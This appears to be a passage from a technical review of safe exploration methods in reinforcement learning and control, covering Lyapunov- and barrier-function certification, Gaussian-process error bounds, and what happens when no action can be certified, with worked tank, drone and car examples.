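*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to a system that moves from state to state. The agent starts with a controller that is known to work near a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The safe set is the controller's region of attraction, which contains the states from which it brings the system back to the goal without leaving the region. The agent tries to enlarge this region by learning the dynamics and improving the controller.

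A Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving stability, is used to certify such a region. It is a smooth function $v(x)$ of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes $v$ smaller at every step, the system has to approach the goal, as a marble with friction rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The proof needs only a region of the form $v(x) \le c$ in which every state leads to a state with a lower $v$, so there is no need to simulate the whole path back. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a suitable $v$.

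With learned dynamics, the next value of $v$ is uncertain. If the steepest slope of $v$ is $L_v$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the next value is at most

$$v(\mu_n(x,a)) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,a) .$$

A state passes if this upper bound is below $v(x)$. A computer can't check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid. They require $v$ to fall by an extra margin at each grid point, which ensures that it also falls at the states in between. They then look for the controller and the value of $c$ that give the largest certified region.

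Exploratory actions have to meet a weaker condition. They may raise $v$ as long as the next state stays inside the certified region, because the controller can bring the system back from there. For example, suppose a tank has a target of 70 °C and a certified region of 65 to 75 °C, and $v$ is the distance from the target. (The theory requires a smooth function, but the plain distance makes the arithmetic easier.) At 71 °C, an action that the model predicts will heat the tank to 73 °C, give or take 1 °C, raises $v$, but the agent may still try it because the temperature will be at most 74 °C.

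Among all such state-action pairs, the agent picks the one whose next value of $v$ is most uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the system then never leaves the true region of attraction. They also compare the agent with an ideal observer who starts from the same safe pairs and knows the effect of every safe action on $v$ to within $\epsilon$. After a finite number of readings, the agent has certified at least as much as this observer could. The number of readings needed grows with the number of grid points and with $1/\epsilon^2$.

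The proof assumes that the agent can drive the system to any state in the region to take a reading. The implemented algorithm gives up the exploration guarantee to run faster, and it tries only actions close to those of the current controller. The controller changes a little at a time, so readings of very different actions are unlikely to enlarge the region.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The prior model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the first controller pushed too gently and was stable only in a small region. After 50 data points, a neural network controller had a much larger certified region, which lay inside the true stable region, and the pendulum never fell. They again used a constant $\beta$ of 2, which they say makes the condition hold for each state separately rather than jointly. The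 size of the grid is another obstacle. With 100 values per coordinate, a pendulum with two coordinates needs 10,000 grid points, and a drone with six needs a trillion.

### Learning even when the plan goes wrong

Prajapat and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent can reach the state where it plans to take a reading. Their agent also runs continuously, so nobody has to return it to its starting point between experiments.

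The agent plans $H$ steps ahead, and each plan has to meet two requirements. Under all plausible dynamics, it must keep the system within its constraints and end in the safe set. Under at least one of the plausible dynamics, it must pass through a state-action pair where the model is still uncertain. Safety is therefore pessimistic and information-gathering is optimistic. To measure uncertainty, they use the full width of the model's error band,

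$$W_n(x,a) = 2\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,a),$$

and the plan must pass through a pair where $W_n$ is at least $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$. The agent carries out the plan, keeps the readings from all pairs where $W_n$ was at least a smaller threshold $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$, updates the model and plans again. It stops when no plan meets both requirements.

An optimistic plan can improve the model even if it fails to reach its target. Suppose a car is meant to measure how it handles at 20 m/s in a certain bend, and the plan is based on good grip. If the road is slippery, the car slides wide and never reaches the bend at that speed, but the slide shows that the road is slippery, which the model did not predict. In general, the car either follows the plan closely and takes the intended reading, or strays far from it, in which case the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way and the car has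 taken a reading there.

The proof makes this precise. Suppose the car passed only through pairs where $W_n$ was below $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$. At each step, the distance between the planned and the true state can then grow by at most a factor of $L + L_W$, plus $\epsilon_{\text{data}} + b$. Here $L$ limits how strongly the dynamics amplify a difference between two states, $L_W$ is the steepest slope of $W_n$, and $b$ is the largest possible noise. Over the whole plan, the distance stays below $S(\epsilon_{\text{data}} + b)$, where

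$$S = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (L + L_W)^i .$$

The true state is therefore close to the planned one when the plan reaches its uncertain pair, so $W_n$ must be large there too. Choosing

$$\epsilon_{\text{plan}} = \epsilon_{\text{data}} + L_W\,S\,(\epsilon_{\text{data}} + b)$$

makes it at least $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$, which contradicts the assumption. Every plan therefore yields at least one useful reading.

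The longer the plan, the more uncertain its target must be. With $L = 1$, $L_W = 0.1$, no noise and $\epsilon_{\text{data}} = 0.1$ °C, the error band at the target must be at least 0.26 °C wide for a 10-step plan and 1.9 °C wide for a 31-step plan.

If a plan had to be informative under all plausible dynamics, the agent would have the most trouble finding experiments when it most needed them, even though such a requirement would seem more reliable. Prajapat and colleagues object to an earlier method that did something similar, because the less the agent knows, the harder it is to guarantee that a reading will be informative.

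### How long can exploration last?

An agent can't keep finding new uncertainty forever. Each plan yields at least one reading from a place where the error band was at least $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$ wide. The sum of the squared widths over $n$ plans is therefore at least $n\,\epsilon_{\text{data}}^2$. But the same sum can't exceed a multiple of the information that the readings can contain. This gives

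$$n\,\epsilon_{\text{data}}^2 \;\le\; C\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n, \qquad C = \frac{8H}{\ln(1 + H/\sigma_w^2)},$$

where $\gamma_n$ is the maximum information gain and the kernel is scaled so that the prior variance is at most 1. For common kernels, the right-hand side grows more slowly than $n$, so the inequality must fail at some point, and the agent has to stop before then. Halving $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$ at least quadruples the number of plans that the bound allows.

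With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its constraints at all times and exploration ends after a finite number of plans. At that point the agent can certify every policy that is truly safe by a margin $\epsilon$ and connected, through other safe policies, to those it could certify at the start. These policies may need a few extra steps at the beginning to reach the right starting state within the safe set.

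The theorem holds only if the user knows a bound on the norm of the dynamics and the noise has a hard limit. The dynamics, the policies and the error band must all have limited slopes. The backup controller must keep the system inside a safe set, with some margin, under all plausible dynamics. The most unusual assumption is that, under any plausible dynamics, a controller can steer the system from any state in the safe set to any other within a fixed time. A tank that heats quickly may take hours to cool, so it would not meet this assumption if the time limit were short.

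The constants in the theorem are very large. The bound allows about 670,000 plans before exploration has to end if each plan has 10 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, $\epsilon_{\text{data}} = 0.1$, and $\beta = 7.6$ and $\gamma = 10$ as in the earlier example. It allows more if $\gamma$ keeps growing.

The margin $\epsilon$ is a bigger problem. Without noise, it must be more than $4S\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ even if the policy's slope is at most 1. With $L = 1$ and $L_W = 0.1$, this is 165 times $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$, so a margin of 1 °C requires the agent to learn the tank's response to within about 0.006 °C. Noise also sets a minimum margin that more data cannot lower. In the same example, noise of up to 0.1 °C forces $\epsilon$ above 12.5 °C. The guarantee of finding safe policies would then cover only those that keep a tank with an 80 °C limit below 67.5 °C. A smaller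 $L$ helps a great deal, and Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds grow exponentially with the length of the plan when $L$ is above 1. A large margin weakens the guarantee that the agent will eventually find most of the safe policies, but not the guarantee that the system stays within its constraints while learning.

### Learning only what the task needs

Exploring everything that is safe to explore can take far longer than the task requires. Prajapat and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, SageDynX, which stops exploring once further learning could not improve the result by much.

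SageDynX solves two planning problems. The optimistic one asks how much reward the agent could earn if the most favourable of the plausible dynamics were true. The pessimistic one looks for the highest reward the agent can be sure of with a certified policy. It takes the reward expected under the mean model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty along the way. The agent stops exploring when

$$J_{\text{pessimistic}} \ge J_{\text{optimistic}} - K\epsilon,$$

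where $K$ is a constant. Suppose a certified heater setting is sure to earn €40 per batch, and no setting would earn more than €41 under any plausible dynamics. An operator who doesn't mind losing €1 can stop, even if the model knows almost nothing about half of the dial. If a hotter setting might earn €60, the operator has a reason to explore, and knows where to look. Prajapat and colleagues suggest taking readings close to the path of the optimistic plan, since uncertainty elsewhere doesn't affect the decision.

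The agent also saves time by not returning to the safe set after every experiment. It only has to make sure that it could return. As soon as it has a useful reading, it updates the model and plans again from its current state. If it can't find an informative plan from that state, it goes back to the safe set and looks for one there.

Under the theorem for SageDynX, the agent has the same safety guarantee, stops exploring within the same number of plans, and ends with a policy whose reward is within $K\epsilon$ of the best it could have reached. The theorem additionally assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics to within $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$ throughout the safe set for every allowed action, including those that would take the system out of the safe set. The safety guarantee holds indefinitely, but the reward guarantee covers only a finite number of steps.

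Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in three simulations, with ten random seeds each:

| | Pendulum | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coordinates | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Data points at the start | 27 | 256 | 64 |
| Sampled models in the safety check | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Steps that the two-stage method spent exploring | not tested | 500 | 1,000 |

The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path in a steady wind without leaving a box, and the car had to follow an elliptical track between two walls. The experimenters measured regret, which is the agent's distance from an ideal agent that knew the true dynamics, added up over time. One baseline never updated its model, and a two-stage baseline explored before it tried to follow the path.

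In both tasks, SageDynX had about a tenth of the baselines' regret. It strayed from the path at first to gather data and then followed the ideal agent closely. It had no observed constraint violations in either task. Computing a sequence of actions for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, less than the car's 60-millisecond time step, so the method is fast enough for a small system of this kind.

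The comparison with the two-stage method depends partly on how long the experimenters made that method explore. The car's reference path took 500 steps per lap, and the two-stage agent explored for two laps' worth of steps before trying to follow the track. A shorter exploration phase might have narrowed the gap. The experiments do show that an agent can learn enough for a task while doing it, without learning everything first.

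The experiments provide less evidence about safety. The guarantee for planning with sampled models requires the agent to tighten its constraints by an amount that depends on the number of samples. The experimenters skipped this step and chose a number of samples that seemed to work well. The drone also started with data from across its allowed range of states and actions, which a real drone would have had to collect safely first.

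### Random disturbances and recurrent networks

Prajapat and colleagues treat noise as a disturbance with a hard limit. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, instead learn how random the system is. Their example is a robot in turbulent air, where the wind varies much more in some places than in others. They describe each control strategy by a few numbers and run it several times from the same starting conditions. From these runs they estimate the distribution of the robot's position and the probability that it is in the safe region. They then use kernel regression to extend these estimates to untried strategies.

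The method can start from a single strategy known to be safe. In each round, it picks the most uncertain strategy whose probability of safety has a high enough lower confidence bound. The robot must also be likely enough to end up somewhere from which it can return to the start. The method therefore suits a drone that can land and try again, but not a system that runs without interruption. The safety constraint applies to each moment separately, not to the whole run.

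Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that the method learns faster when the dynamics are smoother. If the dynamics are smooth enough, the number of strategies it has to try before all remaining uncertainty is below $\eta$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\eta^3$. Each strategy also has to be run many times, and it is enough for the number of runs to grow in proportion to the cube of the number of strategies. Making $\eta$ ten times smaller therefore raises the bound on strategies by a factor of a thousand and the sufficient number of runs of each by a factor of a billion. Fewer may be enough, but these numbers show how much data it takes to learn a distribution instead of a single function.

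In a simulation with 1,000 rounds, stricter safety constraints left the model much less accurate. The experimenters compared its predictions with the true probability of safety for 1,000 randomly chosen strategies. The mean squared error was 0.002 with no safety constraint, 0.37 when the method allowed a 50% risk, and 0.70 when it allowed 10%. Since probabilities range from 0 to 1, an error of 0.70 means the predictions were nearly useless for most strategies. The model probably erred mostly on the side of caution, because the regression returns to zero far from the data and so rates untried strategies as unsafe. A cautious agent can therefore end up with a model that is informative only about strategies similar to those it has tried.

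Control engineers use the term dual control for steering a system and learning about it with the same actions. According to Prajapat and colleagues, most work on active learning in predictive control relies on heuristics and has no strong guarantees of exploration. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) extends the stopping rule of SageDynX to a recurrent neural network, which has an internal state that carries information from one step to the next. The method trains the network in advance and then updates only its last layer. The output depends linearly on that layer, so a simple formula updates both the estimate and its uncertainty after every reading. The agent doesn't have to store old data. It also doesn't need enclosing sets or sampled trajectories, because it treats the network's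 internal state as known exactly.

The controller switches between two modes. While the gap between the pessimistic and optimistic costs is large, it steers the system towards informative states while taking the operating cost into account. Once the gap is small enough, it stops exploring and only minimises the cost. It can start exploring again if the goal changes and takes the system into conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain. This suits a plant that has to respond to changing prices, since a price change may move the best operating point to one that the controller hasn't needed to explore.

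Boca de Giuli and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated district heating network that supplies hot water to five groups of buildings. The controller set the temperature of the water leaving the heating station to minimise electricity costs within limits on power and temperature. Over one simulated day, it stayed within the limits, and its costs were comparable to those of a controller that knew the true parameters. But it had to learn only the 14 unknown numbers in the model's last layer, and it took the other layers from the same model that defined the true parameters. In a real heating network, those fixed layers would also contain errors, which the model's error bounds don't cover.

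## What happens when no action can be certified?

A filter that rejects a proposed action has to substitute one it can certify, and sometimes there isn't one. The agent may start with too little information to certify anything. It may lose its last certified action while running, because the system has moved into conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain. Or it may have plenty of certified actions but no certified way to reach a better region that is also safe.

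### Nothing certified at the start

Suppose the tank's heater dial has no markings, so any position could be full power. The operator can't certify any setting as safe, and taking a reading to find out what a setting does means applying it uncertified. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) state in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* that safe learning is impossible without assumptions about the dynamics, since for any starting state one can imagine dynamics that quickly take the system out of the safe region.

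Every method therefore starts from something the user already knows to be safe, such as a backup controller, a single setting or a policy. A data set can also be the starting point if it narrows the model's uncertainty enough to certify some action. But somebody had to collect those data, either with a policy known to be safe or by taking a risk.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes practical sources of the initial knowledge. Engineers usually know the equations of a robot and need only set ranges for its mass, friction and damping. Without equations, they can fit a Gaussian process or an ensemble of neural networks to existing data. The layout of the task can also help. When a simulated unicycle had to avoid an obstacle, the algorithm first certified the states where the unicycle was already past the obstacle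 and heading away from it.

A small difference in initial knowledge can decide whether exploration starts. In another of their simulations, an object moved along a line and had to keep its position and speed within limits. The experimenters told the agent the exact dynamics in a small region around rest. When this region had a radius of 2 for states and 1 for actions, the agent eventually certified every state-action pair that was truly safe. With a radius of 1 for both, it certified 0.44% of them. When it knew only the resting point, it certified 0.04% and could do little more than stay still.

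### Losing the last certified action

An agent that starts with certified actions can still run out of them. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, address this problem for filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach the boundary of its safe region. Their filter passes an action $a$ if

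$$\nabla h(x)^\top \mu_N(x,a) - L_h\beta_N\sigma_N(x,a) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\mu_N$ is the predicted rate of change of the state after $N$ readings, $\sigma_N$ combines the standard deviations of its coordinates, and $L_h$ is the steepest slope of $h$. If no action passes, the controller switches from subtracting the uncertainty to adding it, and applies

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[\nabla h(x)^\top \mu_N(x,a') + L_h\beta_N\sigma_N(x,a')\right].$$

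When no action can be certified, one rule is to take the action that could, within the model's margin of error, move the system away from danger fastest. Suppose a tank is at 70 °C, where the barrier condition lets it warm by at most 1 °C a minute, and its cooling valve has two unlabelled positions. The model predicts that the left position will warm the tank by 0.5 °C a minute, give or take 1 °C, and the right one by 0.8 °C, give or take 2.5 °C. Neither can be certified, because either could warm the tank by more than 1 °C a minute. The rule picks the right position because it might cool the tank by 1.7 °C a minute, whereas the left could cool it by at most 0.5 °C. If the tank cools, the danger recedes, and if it doesn't, the temperature reading rules out that possibility and improves the model.

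The controller is now deliberately applying uncertified actions, so safety depends on learning fast enough. Let $M_x$ be the highest speed at which the state can change under any action, and $M_h$ the largest size of $\nabla h$. The system then needs at least $h(x)/(M_h M_x)$ to reach the boundary. If $\Delta N$ readings are enough to restore a certified action, the controller must take one every

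$$\Delta t = \frac{h(x)}{M_h\, M_x\, \Delta N} .$$

A tank at 70 °C that can warm by at most 2 °C a minute would need at least five minutes to reach its limit of 80 °C. If 50 readings are enough, the operator needs one every 6 seconds to collect them in that time. At 79 °C, the interval would be 0.6 seconds.

The proof that a finite number of readings is enough resembles the argument that exploration has to end. Capone and colleagues assume that every state has an action that satisfies the true barrier condition with a margin of at least $\epsilon$. The chosen action's optimistic value is at least as high as the true value of that safe action. If the chosen action still fails the pessimistic test, its optimistic and pessimistic values must differ by more than $\epsilon$, so the reading comes from a place where the model is quite uncertain. Only a limited number of readings can come from such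 places before the model is accurate enough to certify an action.

The theorem has the following conditions:

- The designer knows a barrier function $h$ for the true system, and the safe region is bounded.
- In every state, some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition with the margin $\epsilon$.
- The designer knows the speed limit $M_x$ and a bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics.
- The noise is Gaussian, and the system starts strictly inside the safe region.
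- The controller can take readings and update its model as often as the formula requires.

Capone and colleagues describe their method as the first to guarantee safety through online learning without a prior model or a backup controller. This is true in the narrow sense that the designer doesn't have to know which action is safe. But the designer must know that a safe action exists in every state, which can be just as hard to establish. For example, finding a barrier function for a car approaching a stationary lorry requires knowing roughly how well the car's brakes work. A speed limit is easier to obtain, at least for the tank, because its heater has a known maximum power. The norm bound is as hard to justify here as anywhere else.

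The required number of readings is another difficulty. The theorem asks for

$$\Delta N \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln N - \ln \eta\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of data points at the start. The number $\eta$ gets smaller as the noise increases, as $\epsilon$ shrinks and as the system gains coordinates. This formula appears to be much too optimistic. At one point the proof replaces $\Delta N$ with a power of itself, the sixth for a system with two state coordinates and one action, and never converts the result back. With ten initial data points and the remaining constants combining to 1, the formula gives 58 readings, while the inequality behind it needs about 24 million. The conclusion that some finite number is enough seems to survive, but a controller that relied on the formula could take readings far too slowly.

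Capone and colleagues set the interval between readings by hand in their simulations instead of using the formula. They chose 0.00001, which is 100,000 readings a second if the unit is seconds. Their cruise control, which had to keep a car a safe distance behind another, often had no certified action at first. After about 6 seconds it always had one, and the car did not come too close at any point. A simulated drone always had a certified action after 2 seconds. At lower reading rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than random actions did. Few real controllers could update a Gaussian process 100,000 times a second, so the method is most plausible for slow systems such as the tank.

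### Learning to brake before braking is necessary

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, try to prevent this situation instead of recovering from it. For example, a car may be speeding up while it is still far behind the one in front. All its data come from accelerating, so they show little about how the car responds to braking. When the car gets close enough to need its brakes, the filter may be unable to certify any braking force.

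The method therefore monitors whether the model knows at least one direction of action well enough to rely on it. In a system with a single action, let $w$ be the estimated effect of one unit of action on $\dot h$, and $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation of that estimate. The condition is

$$|w| > \beta\,\sigma_g .$$

If the condition holds, the model's estimate is precise enough to show whether a positive or a negative action makes the system safer, and a large enough action in that direction passes the test. In the earlier heater example, the gain was 0.4 °C per minute for each unit of the setting, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\beta = 7.6$, the right-hand side is 0.38, just below 0.4, so the condition barely holds. At a tank temperature where the standard deviation was 0.053, it would fail. With several actions, the algorithm checks the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares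 the expected effects with their uncertainty.

When the condition is close to failing, the controller briefly acts in the safer direction and records the result. Castañeda and colleagues call these readings event-triggered because the controller takes them only when needed. The controller also updates the model at regular intervals with readings from normal operation.

They tested this on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 m/s. It started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another car travelling at a constant 14 m/s. The gap in metres had to stay at least 1.8 times the car's speed in metres per second. With no prior data, the car stayed safe but occasionally braked only to gather data on how its brakes worked. When they removed this test braking and kept only the regular updates, the filter could no longer certify any action and the car got too close. With enough good data from the start, the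 car needed no test braking.

Unlike Capone and colleagues, Castañeda and colleagues assume that the condition holds at the start, so the car must start with a little information about braking. Both methods need a barrier function that is valid for the true dynamics. The proof by Castañeda and colleagues also allows the test action to be as large as necessary, but real brakes have a maximum force.

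In *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) calculate how large the test action must be and prove that a minimum time passes between readings. They object that some earlier schemes of this kind could require arbitrarily large actions or infinitely many readings in a finite time. In their cruise control simulation, 116 data points were enough to keep the car safe, whereas a version with regular updates and no test actions ran out of certified actions after about 6 seconds and broke the constraint. Their method needs some initial knowledge, including the fact that the throttle always pushes the car in the same direction and a minimum strength for that push. For digital controllers, the theorem limits the risk for each interval between readings, not for the whole run.

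### A safe region that the agent cannot reach

Suppose the operator adds a chemical to each batch and can choose one of nine doses. The peak pressure must not exceed 10 bar. The operator knows that dose 1 is safe and that neighbouring doses differ by at most 4 bar. The true pressures, which the operator doesn't know, are:

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
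| Peak pressure (bar) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9.5 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

An exact reading of 2 bar at dose 1 certifies doses 2 and 3, because the pressure at dose 3 can be at most 10 bar. A reading of 6 bar at dose 3 certifies dose 4. But after a reading of 8 bar at dose 4, the pressure at dose 5 could still be 12 bar, so the operator has to stop at dose 4. Doses 7 to 9 are safe, and one of them may be much better than dose 4, but the operator will never try them.

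The theorems on safe exploration guarantee nothing about such regions, because they cover only policies connected to the starting point through other safe ones. Here dose 6 breaks the connection. The operator could physically switch from dose 4 to dose 9 in the next batch, so the only obstacle is a lack of information. A drone also faces a physical obstacle if the only passage into the next room is too windy to fly through.

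To explore a separate region, the agent needs a second starting point inside it. Someone would have to carry the drone into the next room, for example. If the chemical's manufacturer guarantees that dose 9 is safe, the agent can certify dose 8 from a reading of 3 bar at dose 9, then dose 7 from a reading of 5 bar at dose 8. Yang and colleagues likewise note that the safe pairs may form several separate regions, and that an agent would probably have to start again inside each one to explore it.

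### Proving that safe learning is impossible

When an agent stops making progress, it may have explored badly, or there may be no safe way to learn more. Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that distinguishes these cases for linear systems, in which the next state is $x_{t+1} = A x_t$ for an unknown $n \times n$ matrix $A$. The user specifies two flat-sided sets: a region where the state must stay and a set of matrices that contains $A$. In each experiment, the user chooses a starting state and observes the next one. The starting state must be safe under every matrix consistent with the data so far.

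The algorithm uses linear programming to find safe starting states quickly. It picks one that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, because otherwise the result could be predicted from earlier results. After $n$ such experiments, it can calculate $A$ exactly. If every safe starting state is a combination of earlier ones and more than one matrix is still possible, it reports that safe learning is impossible. Choosing different experiments would not have helped, because any other safe sequence would have stayed within the same combinations. Longer experiments would not help either, because their first step must also be safe.

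Their example has two state coordinates, which must both stay between 1 and 3. The user knows that

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \le A \le \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

holds for each entry. At first the only safe starting state is $(1,1)$, because from any other allowed state some possible matrix takes a coordinate above 3. Suppose the system moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$. The entries in the first row must then add up to 1, so they are 1 and 0. The entries in the second row add up to 2, which leaves a range of possibilities. But now $(2,1)$ is also a safe starting state, and if the system moves from there to $(2,3)$, the second row must be 1 and 1. The user has found $A$ in two safe experiments. Nobody could have planned both in advance, since $(2,1)$ became safe only after the first result.

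If the system had moved from $(1,1)$ to $(3,2)$ instead, the entries in the first row would have to be 2 and 1, and $(1,1)$ would still be the only safe starting state. Repeating the experiment would give the same result, so the second row would remain unknown and the algorithm would report that safe learning is impossible.

This conclusion depends on what the user knew at the start, and a narrower initial range for one entry in the second row could make learning possible again. The proof also assumes exact measurements and linear dynamics. Ahmadi and colleagues extend some of their calculations of safe starting states to noisy measurements and to certain nonlinear systems. With noise, however, even repeated experiments may not determine $A$ exactly.

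### Exploration as an equilibrium

For nonlinear systems, Yang and colleagues describe the point at which safe exploration has to stop. They represent uncertainty by a set of possible next states for each state-action pair. A feasible zone is a set of pairs that the agent can use forever. Every state in it meets the constraints, and every possible next state has at least one action that is also in the zone. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

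1. Find the largest feasible zone under the present model.
2. Try every pair in that zone, and remove every possible next state that the new data and a known slope limit rule out.

The zone can only grow and the sets of possible next states can only shrink. When neither changes, exploration has reached an equilibrium. The agent needs a better model to enlarge the zone, but it needs data from outside the zone to improve the model. In the dose example, this happens after the reading at dose 4. The pressure at dose 5 is then known only to be between 4 and 12 bar, and further readings at doses 1 to 4 won't narrow that range. Dose 5 stays outside the zone even though it is safe and next to the certified doses. The zone at equilibrium can therefore be smaller than the set of pairs that are truly safe, even when that set is connected.

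Yang and colleagues also prove that the zone can't grow without a slope limit or another continuity assumption, because data from inside the zone would otherwise give no information about pairs outside it.

How much can be certified depends heavily on how tight the slope limit is. In the dose example, an operator who assumed a limit of 5 bar per step would stop at dose 3, and one who assumed 9 bar would never get past dose 1. In the simulation of the object on a line, the true limit was 1.73. With an assumed limit of 1.90, the agent still certified every safe pair, but with 2.00 it certified only 1.08% of them. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it gradually, without going below the true value, but a user who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

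The agent certified about 96% of the safe pairs in the unicycle task and 52% in a pendulum task. The pendulum figure may be low because of a real equilibrium or a shortcut in the algorithm. Finding every next state that the slope limit rules out is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a faster test that can miss some. There were no violations, but for the object on a line, the experimenters had built the initial model around the true next states. This guaranteed that the model contained them, which a real user can't do.

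### Is refusing to act safe?

A filter that cannot certify any action still has to output one, because sending no signal is also an action. Turning off the tank's heater is safe because the tank then cools, but a drone hovering at 20 m hits the ground two seconds after its motors are turned off. Inaction that is safe now can also become unsafe later. Castañeda and colleagues warn about states in which the filter can certify only an action close to zero, because the system may later drift to a state where it has to act. For example, a car approaching a slower one can coast safely for a while, but it eventually has to brake.

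It also matters whether somebody can stop the system from outside. In the failed example with two coordinates, the move from $(1,1)$ to $(3,2)$ is safe because the experiment ends there. One more step would take the first coordinate to 8 and the second to at least 4, both above the limit of 3. Yang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that an experiment, once started, can't end just before a violation.

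Refusing a proposal is safe only if the agent has a certified alternative, such as the stored return plan that Koller and colleagues use. An aircraft in flight might circle at a safe height, but only until its fuel runs out, so its plan must include a landing and be certified before take-off.

A sudden fault can leave an aircraft with no certified action. The optimistic rule of Capone and colleagues makes sense if there is time for several readings, since each one may reveal a safe action. If there is time for only one action, there is no later choice for new information to improve, so the best choice is the action most likely to be safe. For the tank with the unlabelled valve, that is the left-hand position, whereas the optimistic rule picks the right-hand position.

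## Do the guarantees survive neural networks and real robots?

Most of the guarantees described so far depend on Gaussian processes, which become impractical when a system produces a lot of data or has many state coordinates. A robot that learns for 5 million steps collects 500 times as much data as one that learns for 10,000. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings, so exact predictions take 125 million times as long. For 5 million readings, the covariance matrix would have 25 trillion entries and take up about 200 terabytes. Approximations that summarise the data with a few representative inputs are much faster, but the error bounds derived earlier are for the exact calculation.

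More inputs also require more data, because in many dimensions few readings are similar enough to a new state-action pair to reduce its uncertainty. One simulated walking robot, a common test problem, has 17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates, so a grid with only three values per coordinate would have 94 billion points. Camera images are harder still, because a 64-by-64-pixel image has 4,096 inputs, and a kernel that compares images pixel by pixel can treat two views of a thin pole as very different even when the pole has hardly moved.

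### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

The usual replacement is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data but starting from different random weights. Each network predicts the next state. The average of their predictions is the model's prediction, and their disagreement is used as the measure of its epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks learn from the heated tank's readings. They nearly agree at settings the operator has often used, because training fits all five to the same observed temperatures. They can disagree at full power, where there are no readings. If they predict 74, 77, 79, 83 and 86 °C there, their average is just under the 80 °C limit, but the spread shows that the average is unreliable. A filter that requires every network to predict a safe temperature rejects full power.

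Ensembles can learn from millions of readings and compress an image into a short list of useful features. However, they lose the guarantee that the true dynamics always stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction, which is the step of the proof that connects the model to the real system. For a Gaussian process, this guarantee follows from the norm assumption and the formula for $\sigma_n$. An ensemble's disagreement has no such connection to its error. All five networks learn from the same data and usually have the same design, so they can all be wrong in the same way. If the tank's response is a straight line up to setting 5, they may all extend the line and predict 78 °C at setting 9, although the real tank would boil. A larger $\beta$ would help little, because it multiplies a disagreement that is close to zero.

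If the bound holds, the rest of the safety argument still works. But the proof that learning ends in finite time has another step that fails for neural networks, because it assumes that new data never increase the model's uncertainty. This is true of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, but retraining a network can increase its uncertainty.

Users can recalibrate an ensemble by comparing its predictions with held-out readings and widening its error bars to match. This corrects the error bars for conditions like those in the readings, but an exploring agent needs them to be right in new conditions. Recalibration therefore has the same weakness here as conformal prediction.

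### Exploring under pessimistic constraints

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, prove their results for Gaussian processes and then build a version with neural networks. Their algorithm, ActSafe, first explores for a fixed number of episodes without regard to reward. In each one it looks for the policy that will pass through the most uncertain state-action pairs while meeting the constraint under all plausible dynamics:

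$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_{n-1}(x_t, a_t)\|\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f'} J_c(\pi, f') \le d .$$

Here $J_c(\pi, f')$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $f'$. As in Prajapat and colleagues' method, the agent explores optimistically, using the most informative plausible $f$, while applying the constraint pessimistically, using the worst $f'$. After exploring, it tries to maximize reward under the same constraint.

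Given the usual safe starting policy and known norm bound, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within $d$ in every episode. It also guarantees a final policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one the agent could safely reach, but the number of exploration episodes shown to be enough for this is proportional to $T^6/\epsilon^2$. For an episode of 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, accepting a loss of 10 in total reward ($\epsilon = 10$) makes this factor $10^{16}$. The safety guarantee holds even if the agent never completes those episodes.

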